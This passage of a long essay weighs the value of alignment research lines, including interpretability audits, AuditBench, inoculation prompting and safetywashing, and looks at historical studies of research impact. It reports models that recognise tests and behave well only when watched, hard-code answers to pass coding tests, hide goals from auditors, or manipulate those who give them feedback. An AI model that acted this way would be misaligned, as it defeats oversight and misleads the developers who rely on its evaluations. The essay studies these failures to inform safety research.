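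As with WebGPT, Christiano can claim less credit for this work if others would have done it anyway. He answers that doing it before it was commercially important let researchers start sooner on the next step. But he concedes that the next step didn't work for years. To give interesting results, debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else and waited for companies to develop human feedback. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

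He also held that each project on human feedback needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, and that calling the research alignment does not make it good. This standard is stricter than the one many users of the method apply, and his own early project meets it only if the later methods succeed.

### Interpretability, before and after the pragmatic turn

Interpretability researchers started with larger hopes. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented the field's work as the foundation for something much more ambitious. The immediate obstacle was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent many unrelated things. Many researchers hoped that solving this would let them reverse-engineer a network completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, said the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds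 in five years.

One popular tool was the sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning that people can understand. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately a few features could reproduce the original activity, and their scores improved. But six months after the result that started the enthusiasm for the tool, they had learned little about whether it would ever give them what they wanted.

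The team learned more by testing the tool on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. The tool also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. It was better at discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person. The team decided that this benefit didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

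Nanda's favourite example of the pragmatic approach comes from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on one pair of contrasting prompts and found a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

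Researchers therefore did not need a complete understanding of the model to expose a broken safety test before a release. The 8% figure is uncertain because altering a model's activity might cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. Nanda says that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty in this work. Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability.

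*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, appeared the same month as Nanda's announcement and defends the older aim. It compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows a programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why an alignment method works also has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

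The researcher's evidence is that the circuits used to explain behaviours have become much smaller. In 2022 a team explained one simple behaviour with a circuit, or working part of a network, of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The researcher's own team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They check each circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with its average value and confirming that the behaviour remains.

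However, they do this by training new models that are easier to read. Explaining a model that someone else built is harder. Every current method also scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. The next target is a fully understood version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model.

One commenter objected that no person could hold all the detail of a modern AI system in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do, but still wanted people to pursue it. Another commenter pointed out that pragmatic methods may stop being useful once developers train against them, because training can teach a model to hide whatever these methods detect. Understanding the cause of a fault might let developers remove it.

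In AuditBench (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues tested both camps' approaches by giving their investigator one extra tool at a time. The most successful tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and didn't need access to the target model's internals.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Varied prompts for continuing raw text | No | 58.0% |
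| Varied prompts for writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Honesty steering hurt the investigation because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing these. Other interpretability tools helped with some targets. On the easiest group of models, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against revealing their behaviour they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator found one model's hidden hostility to AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, up from one, but it succeeded in 15 with two of the prompt-writing tools.

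This is a disappointing result after years of interpretability research, but the test was limited. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to follow up good evidence. For example, it read features about the format of programming problems but did not work out that the target was cheating on them. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. The results are also weak evidence about the ambitious programme, because its supporters never claimed that present tools were good enough.

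### MIRI's foundational research

Unlike most of these cases, MIRI's research on agents started as an attempt to sketch a full alignment proposal. Its best-known result is logical induction, a theory published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and colleagues. The theory describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price works as a probability. The prices are good if no trader who follows an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

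If the market kept pricing a certain kind of statement at 50 cents when such statements always turned out to be true, a simple trader could get rich buying them. Good prices must therefore reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, often long before anyone has a proof. A reasoner whose probabilities work like these prices would give about a 10% chance to a very distant digit of pi being 7, until it had time to calculate the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard, though theirs is much too slow to use.

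As MIRI expected, developers don't train or test models with the theory. The practical benefits were supposed to come from the wider programme, which moved too slowly. In 2020 the institute said that newer research it had begun in 2017, most of it private, had also made less progress than it had hoped. By 2024 it had made policy and public communication its main priorities. Its leaders still thought the theoretical problems were real, but no longer expected anyone to solve them before systems that could kill everyone arrived. They now wanted governments to stop the development of such systems.

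MIRI's money and people did have an indirect effect. Garrabrant also co-wrote the 2019 work on hidden objectives, which has influenced experiments much more than his theory of probability has. That work's main definitions don't require logical induction, and it uses bottle caps and mazes as examples. This fits adamShimi's view that most deconfusion needs only simple tools. It is also a reason to be careful about crediting a theorem with everything its authors and funders did afterwards.

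### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a much smaller result, and other researchers found its limits within months. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on four kinds of flawed training data. In one experiment, every example contained a coding problem and a solution that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. The researchers added an instruction to each problem asking for this kind of cheating, then left it out when they tested the model on new problems.

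The model cheated less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also produced more correct solutions than it had before this training, even though every example contained cheating. It had apparently learned how to write code and follow a format without picking up the habit of cheating. Another experiment used restaurant reviews as training data, with a misleading link between a review's topic and its score. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by training on this data.

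The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Developers can choose among instructions by checking beforehand which ones produce the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction produced correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. Squaring these shows that the check accounts for about a third to four-fifths of the variation, so it is a useful but not dependable guide. Anthropic also reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

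Others took up the method quickly. Wichers and colleagues had used only example answers, but researchers working at the same time applied a version of the method to reinforcement learning. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a follow-up by one of the technique's originators, reports that Anthropic had since used it to keep cheating that arose naturally in training from leading to wider misalignment. The writer was surprised that telling a model it was a "malicious evil assistant" could be enough.

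A model trained with the same instruction can still behave badly afterward. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. The finished models still behaved badly under some other prompts, including a harmless one, and an ordinary test could easily miss this. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the training instruction as a trigger that a user might restore, deliberately or by accident. It tests a repair in which developers restore the instruction and train the model to answer as it would have without it.

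This method developed as a partial method ought to. Within about eight months, a simple idea led to a specific failure and an attempt to fix it, and nobody needed a full proposal to do this. It is harder to say whether the method has made deployed models much safer, since Redwood Research finds serious misbehaviour that this and similar techniques have not fixed in practice.

### When better safety scores mean little

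A method can also look like progress when nothing has become safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) proposed a way to check for this. For many models, it combined each model's scores on ordinary capability tests into one number, using the weighted sum that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. It then calculated how closely scores on each safety test followed that number from model to model.

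"Safetywashing" found that scores on many popular safety tests, including a well-known test of truthfulness, correlated closely with models' general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety, the practice the title refers to. Scores on tests of social bias correlated with capability much less. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

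Suppose the correlation between capability and safety scores is 0.9. Differences in capability then account for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in safety scores, leaving 19% for everything else, including deliberate safety work. A researcher whose method raises such a score would have to show that the next model wouldn't have reached the same score without the method.

The correlation doesn't show that the safety property is unimportant. A truthful model is better than an untruthful one whatever the reason, and companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if their spending worked. Comparing the same model with and without a method is more informative. Wichers and colleagues did this, so a general rise in capability can't explain their results. Sonnet 4.5 is more troubling than any correlation, because it reached a perfect score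 partly by recognising the test.

### Critch's warning

In 2024, Critch, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", argued more broadly that no technical field is certain to help, and that alignment certainly isn't. He observed that technical researchers want to find such a field so that they won't have to think about company ethics or international politics. An obedient AI system will help its user build an unsafe one if asked. A truthful system will answer the same user's questions accurately, and interpretability tools will help developers build their next model faster.

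He also objects to sorting research into safety work, which protects people, and capability work, which brings AGI closer. He thinks safety advances almost always bring AGI closer too, because companies immediately use anything that gets a system to do what they want. Bringing AGI closer might even be safer in some circumstances, for instance if waiting would let someone suddenly apply a huge amount of unused computing power. So a researcher has to consider who will receive an idea and what they will do with it.

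A commenter replied that a disaster caused by an obedient system would be misuse of a successfully aligned system. If accidents are a much greater danger than misuse, research on obedience could still help on average, even without a detailed forecast of who will use it. Another commenter thought that public demonstrations of danger, such as removing the safeguards from one of Meta's models, were overwhelmingly good. Someone answered that the same knowledge would look quite different if a secretive company had it. Critch welcomed the goal of aligning AI with human flourishing, but said nobody could tell whether technical work served that goal without some account of how people would use the technology.

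The cases above support his main point better than they support his "almost always". Human feedback did make AI more useful, and the dispute is over how many weeks it sped up AI development. Inoculation prompting could also speed up development, because it lets developers keep using training data they know is flawed. But logical induction has had no visible effect on the speed of AI development.

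The practical effects of interpretability research are disputed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes among its practical benefits a discovery about how image models store information, which led to better image models. In a separate discussion, an interpretability researcher doubted that the field had yet made any major contribution to capability that would not have happened without it. Another participant replied that Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks, an influence that no one could trace to a particular product. The work's benefits for safety could be just as difficult to trace.

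Critch's argument implies that "this is safety research" is a poor answer to someone who asks whether a project is good or bad. A better answer would identify which developers are likely to use the result, and whether they would use it to fix a fault or to release a product sooner. The argument doesn't settle whether any particular project is good or bad, and Critch offers no simple way to find out.

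### The projects nobody remembers

All these histories come from a biased sample, because people remember ideas that worked or that came from famous organisations. As a hypothetical example, if five of 100 early projects succeeded, and people remember all five but only a tenth of the failures, they will recall about ten failures. The success rate will then seem to be about one in three, when it was actually one in twenty.

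We know about some dead ends because researchers were candid about them. Nanda's team said its work on sparse autoencoders had gone much more slowly than it should have. MIRI said its private research had been disappointing, though outsiders can't learn much from results they haven't seen. Researchers who drop a project after a few discouraging months usually publish nothing.

Hindsight also makes the influence of earlier work seem more direct than it was. It is easy to connect the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser to the audits of 2025 by leaving out everything else the auditors read and the other 2019 definitions that nobody used. Hindsight can also lead people to undervalue earlier work. They may forget that someone had to invent a concept that is now familiar, and the harm done by human feedback may stand out because ChatGPT became so famous.

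A few successes are still enough to refute the claim that work without a full proposal can never help, but they don't show how likely a new project is to succeed. To estimate that, somebody would have to choose a group of projects before knowing how they turned out. For example, a reviewer in 2030 could pick 20 agendas at random from Arb Research's 2025 list of roughly 70, ask developers which ones had changed how they train or test models, and ask the researchers what became of the rest.

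## What studies of other sciences show about indirect contributions

Alignment is too young a field for us to tell how often indirect work helps. Other fields have longer records, and since the 1960s researchers have traced weapons, medicines and inventions back to the science behind them. Public agencies funded much of this tracing to find out whether research with no practical aim was worth the money.

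### Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense and the armed services spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes their attempt to find out what they had gained from it. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. They looked for science or technology in each system that the previous generation of equipment had lacked, then traced it back to the people who first had the idea and showed that it could work. They called each episode an event and documented 710 of them.

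The teams classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. They also separated basic research done to solve an assigned problem from "undirected" research done to extend knowledge. Sherwin and Isenson, who summarised the results in *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967), attributed 0.3% of the events to undirected science, which would be about two of the 710.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much undirected science, had expressed concern about a draft of these findings and commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES, published in 1968, followed five innovations back as far as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video recorder, a chemical technique called matrix isolation, and the magnetic ferrites used in computer memory. The history of ferrites began with work on crystals in 1895. About 70% of the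 events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, meaning research done without a practical goal.

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only events after 1945, so for a missile finished in 1960, it covered only the previous 15 years. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened 20 years before the innovation. Suppose an invention depended on 100 events, of which 70 were non-mission research, 20 were mission-oriented research and 10 were late development work. At those rates, a study that looks back only 20 years will find 21 of the non-mission events, about 12 of the mission-oriented ones and all 10 of the development ones. The share of non-mission research falls from 70% to just under half.

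That is still far from 0.3%, so the window can't be the whole explanation. Hindsight also counted only what was new in each system compared with its predecessor, which left out everything the two had in common. Its investigators acknowledged that the designers had used Newton's and Maxwell's laws far more often than any recent discovery. TRACES mostly chose new kinds of device, which probably depend more directly on basic science than an improved torpedo does. Hindsight also gave the transistor no more weight than a new manufacturing technique.

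The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Nearly all of the next generation of weapons drew on older undirected research, but recent undirected research had contributed very little to them. Sherwin and Isenson said that their results did not call into question the value of undirected research over 50 years or more.

### How the research reached engineers

Project Hindsight's percentages are less relevant to alignment than its finding that a greatly improved weapon typically combined 100 to 200 separate advances, each of which made a negligible difference on its own. Researchers who worked on one of these advances could reasonably have doubted that they were contributing to anything. But the weapon's designers already had a working predecessor and could measure whether the new missile flew further. People who think alignment lacks a central concept would say that it has neither a working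 predecessor nor a comparable way to measure progress.

More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering thought research was most likely to be used when the scientists doing it and the engineers who needed it knew about each other. This supports asking conceptual researchers to name someone who is waiting for their answer, but the support is weaker than it looks because the investigators did not count the scientists who knew who needed their results and failed to produce any.

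Undirected science mostly helped in less visible ways, by training the people who later did the applied work, producing instruments that engineers adopted, and supplying the contents of their handbooks. Sherwin and Isenson thought that it entered technology mainly after being condensed into well-established general theory or organized into textbooks and university courses. Conceptual alignment research might reach engineers in the same way. A clear explanation of how the objective a model learns can differ from the one it was rewarded for may do more good in a course for engineers than in the paper that introduced the idea, and whoever writes that course also contributes to alignment.

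### Medical advances and a failed replication

The most influential study of this kind, *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science* (1976), was about medicine. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung diseases, then worked with consultants to identify 529 key articles behind those advances. Of these articles, 41% reported work done without a clinical purpose, and 62% reported basic research. The second figure is higher because Comroe and Dripps counted any research into a mechanism as basic, even when the subjects were patients.

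Research funders often cited these numbers. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) says many people took them to justify paying for laboratory work. In Britain, the research councils' spending on basic research rose from 42% of civil research and development in 1991/92 to 61% in 1998/99, although it would be hard to show that Comroe and Dripps were directly responsible.

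*Comroe and Dripps revisited* (Smith, 1987) criticised the study as unscientific and called for bigger and better ones. In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat the original study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then devised a replacement. Experts chose five important advances through a structured survey, and the researchers used publication databases to trace the work behind them. Between 2% and 21% of that work was basic research, which took about 17 years to lead to the advance.

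These lower figures should not be read as a correction of the 62%, because they concern another branch of medicine and come from another method. Grant and colleagues themselves warned readers not to make too much of them. The failed replication mainly shows how much such percentages depend on who chooses the key articles and what they mean by "basic". Hindsight's results were more consistent between teams. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The larger sample included about 90% of the smaller one, and both showed much the same pattern of who had funded the work and who had done it.

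Anyone estimating what share of current alignment practice came from conceptual research would face the same difficulty, because the answer would depend on whether they counted, for example, an experiment designed to illustrate a theoretical worry.

### What a citation shows

Later researchers used large sets of citations instead of expert judgement. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, 2017) examined 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, whereas about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. The grants were therefore linked to patents mostly indirectly. Grants for basic research were about as likely to be cited in a patent as grants for applied research.

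Li, Azoulay and Sampat started with the grants and traced what came of them, so their sample includes the failures. Someone choosing a project today, like those grant holders, does not know what will come of the work. Around 70% of the grants had not produced anything that a patent cited, although the later grants had had less time to do so.

In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured longer chains of citations. They linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles and counted the smallest number of citations between an article and any later patent. An article that a patent cites is one step away, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on. Of the articles that had been cited at least once, 80% were connected to a later patent, usually two to four steps away. Of the patents, 61% led back to an article.

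These figures are less impressive than they sound, because long citation chains reach almost everywhere. If each article cites 30 others and none of them overlap, three steps back from a single article lead to 27,000 more. Many of the links also mean very little. Inventors in the United States have to disclose earlier work they know to be relevant, so a patent may cite an article its inventor never used. If only three citations in ten reflect real dependence and the links are independent, the chance that all three links in a particular chain do so is 0.3³, or about 3%.

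Citations also usually leave out teaching, such as an introductory calculus course, and ideas so well known that authors no longer cite them. Even a citation that reflects real dependence doesn't show that the earlier work made a difference, since another team might have published the same result a month later. To measure the difference it made, researchers would have to compare similar fields, one of which received extra money more or less by accident. A patent is also only a claim to an invention, and many patented inventions never reach anyone who could use them.

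Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of whether a project contributed to alignment. A developer's account of what the company would have done without a paper is much better evidence than a hundred later papers that cite it.

### Why some people should work on the less promising approach

Hindsight's investigators also noticed that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people outside the recognised experts in a field. In a sample of these cases, the researcher had disagreed with colleagues about the best approach, left, and found funding elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field should have several sources of funding. The investigators studied only successes, so they could not tell how many other dissenters had left and achieved nothing. Philosophers of science, however, have a general argument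 for wanting some dissenters.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that the best choice for a community can differ from the best choice for each member considered alone. Suppose six researchers want to solve a problem, and there are two independent approaches, either of which would solve it if it worked. Approach A is more likely to work than approach B with the same number of people, but each person added to an approach raises its chance of success by less than the one before. The numbers below are invented.

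| People on A | People on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

If all six join A, the approach they think most likely to work, they have a 54% chance of success. They would do better if two of them worked on B, even though all six correctly believe that B is less promising. The sixth person on A adds only one percentage point. The first person on B adds more than that as long as B has just over a 2% chance of success with one person working on it.

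Kitcher observed that self-interest can help with this. Suppose the credit goes to one person, chosen at random from those working on whichever approach succeeds first. With all six researchers on A, each has a 9% chance of the credit. One who moves to B has a 15% chance of succeeding there and, if A beats B half the time when both work, about an 11% chance of the credit. So an ambitious researcher will move. A second will not, because sharing B would give each of them about a 9% chance, while staying on A gives almost 10%. Ambition raises the chance of success from 54% to 60%, but not to the 63% the community could have reached.

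Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Society usually gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. Strevens argues that in such cases the rule spreads researchers especially efficiently among research programmes, because it rewards them only for the discovery that society needed.

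Both models assume that researchers know roughly how likely each approach is to work and how many people are pursuing it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, showed that the good results can disappear when scientists know less than this. Rewarding only the first discovery also encourages researchers to rush and keep secrets, and it gives no reward to those who check the winner's work.

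Alignment fits these assumptions badly. Its researchers disagree about whether a given approach has a 20% chance of working or almost none, and about whether the approaches are rivals at all. If success requires both a concept and good engineering, as in one version of the earlier two-part example, neglecting either is much worse than one would conclude from Kitcher's numbers. Credit cannot go to the first person to solve the problem when researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like, so it goes to people with visible results. If Wentworth's account of who keeps their funding is right, rewarding visible results draws researchers toward the crowded approaches instead of away from them.

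A funder could still apply Kitcher's point deliberately, by paying a few people to pursue approaches that most of the field considers unlikely to work. This is a good argument for supporting some of the theory that Soares wants, and it would be an equally good argument for supporting engineering in a community of theorists. But it justifies funding a neglected idea only if there is a separate reason to think the idea has at least a small chance of working, because the model doesn't include one.

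### How much of this applies to alignment

The historical studies show that research can be essential to a practical result without being aimed at it. They are much less informative about whether a particular alignment project will help, because most start with something that worked. Hindsight's investigators considered studying failures as well, but had trouble defining failure. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, yet it was one of the most prolific sources of technology for later systems. A failed alignment proposal could be useful in the same way if its designers published what they had learned.

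The delays are a bigger problem. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, and undirected research could take 20 or more. If alignment had the same delays and very capable systems were six years away, more than half of the directed basic research started today would arrive too late, along with nearly all the undirected research. Ideas have sometimes moved faster in alignment. Anthropic was using inoculation prompting within months, and auditors used the 2019 work on hidden objectives about six years after it appeared. But these are the successes that people remember, and both needed much less new theory than the serial research Soares has in mind.

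The weapons designers could also correct their misjudgments during development. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile, and about 60% for the second Minuteman missile, happened after development had started. In at least three cases the military had begun development after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the dates of the events show that it wasn't. The designers had overestimated how well their experience with simpler systems would apply. They discovered the gaps as they built the systems, and researchers filled them.

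Leike could cite this history to show how engineering normally succeeds, since nobody could have listed all the problems beforehand, while Soares could cite it to show that confident experts can be wrong about what they know. It can't settle which of them is right about AI, because missile designers can build another missile after a failed test, but AI developers might not get a second chance. To learn in the same way, alignment researchers need failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm, which is a good reason to build the deliberately misaligned models that Hubinger and others study. Researchers can learn from those failures only to the extent that more capable systems would fail for the same reasons.

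## How a researcher can stay oriented to the hard part

The people who traced weapons and medicines back to their origins already knew which projects had worked. Researchers must choose a project without knowing whether it will work, and then notice in time if it drifts away from the problem they hoped to help with. Several people have recommended habits for doing this, but nearly all of their advice comes from personal experience, and some of them doubt parts of it.

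### Hamming's question

At Bell Labs, the mathematician Richard Hamming joined the chemists at lunch and asked them what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were doing their work at Bell Labs if it wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. He was no longer welcome after that and had to find somewhere else to eat. In the autumn, one of the chemists told him he had thought about the question all summer. The chemist hadn't changed his research, but he thought the exercise had been worthwhile.

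Hamming told this story in a 1986 talk, later printed as *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008). He said a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, however much would follow from a solution. He did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important, because nobody knew how to approach them. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there, although solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

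Wentworth applies the question to alignment in *Principles for alignment agency projects*. He thinks tackling the problems it identifies is probably the most important advice for additional researchers, though he expects most people who aren't already convinced to learn it the hard way, as he did. But almost anyone could use Hamming's condition to justify avoiding the hard part. If Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody has found a good approach to the hard part, it seems to fail that condition, as antigravity does.

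Hamming said that most great scientists know 10 to 20 important problems they are still looking for a way to attack, and that they drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. An alignment researcher working on something more tractable could keep a similar list of the obstacles they consider hardest and check surprising results against it. Hamming also warned against attempting only great problems. He thought fame had led some scientists to stop working on small problems, the "little acorns" from which large results grow.

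For years Richard Hamming reserved Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for large questions such as how computers would change science. Earlier he had noticed that he believed one thing mattered but spent all week on another. He had to change either his goal or his work, so he began working on what he thought was important.

His evidence was decades of watching colleagues and reading biographies, so it has the same bias as histories of successful weapons. When he said that trying to do great work was worth the struggle, he admitted he had never dared to ask people who had tried and failed. He also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors open tended to choose better problems over ten years, but said he couldn't prove cause and effect. Still, setting aside a few hours a week is a small enough commitment to try on weak evidence.

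### Working backwards from the outcome

A theory of change that starts with the research is easy to believe. For example, an interpretability researcher might write that a new tool will help people understand models, and that this understanding will make the models safer.

Starting from the outcome is harder. Suppose the outcome is that a company does not deploy a model that would sabotage its work. Someone with the power to delay the release has to learn about the fault in time and believe it is real. So an auditor has to find the fault in the weeks before release and produce evidence that this person will accept. The researcher then asks what the tool must do, and finds two requirements that were not obvious in the first version. The tool has to be fast, and its results have to persuade someone who doesn't know how it works.

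The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* includes a short theory of change that a working organisation uses. MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, aims to have more people doing this research, whether in existing organisations, in new ones or independently. It pairs newcomers with senior mentors and makes mentoring easier by providing funding, housing, training and logistical support. MATS needs the mentors' cooperation, and its theory of change includes what they get in return, which is research assistance. Soares would probably also want an explanation of how having more researchers leads to more work on the hard part.

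Ngo's objection that Newton could not have predicted the effects of his theories applies mainly to open-ended science. Someone doing such work could write down which confusion they hope to remove and leave the later steps blank. For more applied work, Project Hindsight offers weak support for writing down the steps, since most of the technology it traced came after a group with an application had defined the problem.

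### The builder/breaker exercise

A theory of change can have no missing steps and still depend on a plan that would fail. Builder/breaker is an exercise for finding such failures. The name comes from ARC's report on ELK, which explains its method through a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes plans, and a Breaker, who tries to break them. One person can play both parts. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) gives instructions:

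1. Write down a plausible story about how people could avoid a disaster from AGI. It can be short, and it can involve politics as well as technology.
2. Make the plan more concrete and look for a critical flaw.
3. If the flaw seems repairable, change the plan and look for flaws again.
4. If it doesn't, ask people who are optimistic about similar plans. If they can't rescue it either, start again with a new idea.

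Someone who can't think of a plan can describe the disaster they expect and try to prevent it. Anyone who has a plan but can't find a flaw in it should show it to critics. Participants set aside expert opinion so they can form their own views.

The worked example is an "oracle", an AI system that only makes predictions and so has no reason to act against anyone. The Breaker points out that a safe oracle doesn't stop a rival company from building a dangerous agent six months later. The Builder then proposes asking the oracle which research programmes would be catastrophic and how to persuade the people running them to stop. The example ends there, but an obvious further objection is that an oracle very good at persuading people already has a large influence on the world, which its designers wanted to avoid.

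*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) gives more detail on what the players should aim for. The Builder tries to derive a meaningful guarantee of safety, by sound steps, from few assumptions, all of them explicit and plausible. The Breaker can give a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or in which every assumption holds and the plan still ends badly. The best counterexamples rule out many similar plans at once.

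Demski's main example concerns any attempt to teach a system through feedback. Feedback that fits the lesson people want to teach also fits the lesson "get good feedback", which a capable system might follow by manipulating the people who give the feedback. The Builder has to give a reason why this won't happen, even if the Breaker hasn't shown that it will.

Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail without ruining the case for safety. Suppose three separate arguments support a plan's safety. The first relies on assumptions A and B, the second on A and C, and the third on B and C. If only A is false, the third argument still works, and one argument also survives if only B or only C is false. The plan therefore has a safety margin of one. He warns that people can easily inflate this number by accepting weak arguments.

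A commenter objected that the exercise leads people to discard ordinary methods because of speculative dangers and end up with contorted schemes. Suppose developers reward a network for approaching diamonds, and the Breaker says the network might learn to pursue the reward instead. The commenter would rather find out which training conditions produce that result than give up on the method. Demski replied that the Builder can make this argument, and that players should go back to plans they dropped too early. The commenter's approach is better when an experiment could answer the Breaker's objection, but experiments on current models can't always do that.

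The case for the exercise is that it replaces missing experience. Most scientists learn judgement by seeing their ideas fail, but nobody can yet try out a plan on an AGI. Wentworth's impression, from what he calls very limited data, is that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, and that looking for problems in their own plans can shorten this a lot. In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant reports that Wentworth's exercises helped them acquire and practise research skills. This is encouraging, but one participant's report doesn't show how much they would have learned without the exercises. A training programme could test this by randomly assigning the exercise to half its participants and having outsiders judge everyone's later proposals.

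### Checking where the difficulty has gone

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen recommends that newcomers play builder/breaker mainly on full proposals. He suggests they break about five, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those too. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He says someone who works only on components won't learn about shell games, in which a proposal seems to solve a difficulty but has only moved it.

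Benson-Tilsen's *Shell games* (2022) explains the idea with a medieval design for a perpetual-motion machine. Weights on a wheel swing outward on the way down, so they pull harder than the weights coming up on the other side. A critic asks what moves them outward. The inventor changes the design so that they slide out sideways, which takes almost no energy, but then something has to push them back in. The inventor adds a ramp, which pushes against the wheel. Each part looks reasonable while the critic examines it, because the unexplained work is always done by another part.

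An alignment proposal can have the same fault. It might combine many AI components, each too weak to be dangerous, into a system that does superhuman research. The weakness of the components doesn't make the whole system safe, since somewhere it has to work out how to have large effects on the world. Benson-Tilsen suggests questions that a proposal should answer in the same way each time:

- What superhuman work does the system do, and which parts do it?
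- When does it gain the understanding it needs?
- How does it turn its thinking into large effects?
- What determines the direction of those effects?
- Where do people have to use their judgement, and how much depends on it?

Changing answers are a warning sign, but they don't prove that a proposal fails. As he points out, the load in a sound building may rest on different beams depending on where people put things. Perpetual motion machines are also easier to reject than alignment proposals, because conservation of energy rules them all out. Alignment has no comparable law, so critics have to follow the difficulty from one part of a proposal to the next.

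Demski also recommends playing with the whole problem before choosing a sub-problem. The field has several standard sub-problems but no specific plan that combines them, so a solution to one may not fit the eventual plan. He doesn't object to research that starts from curiosity, and neither he nor Benson-Tilsen asks everyone to keep working on full proposals. An engineer could spend a few weeks looking for flaws in them, then return to a component with a better idea of which plans need it.

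### Inherited assumptions and spare hours

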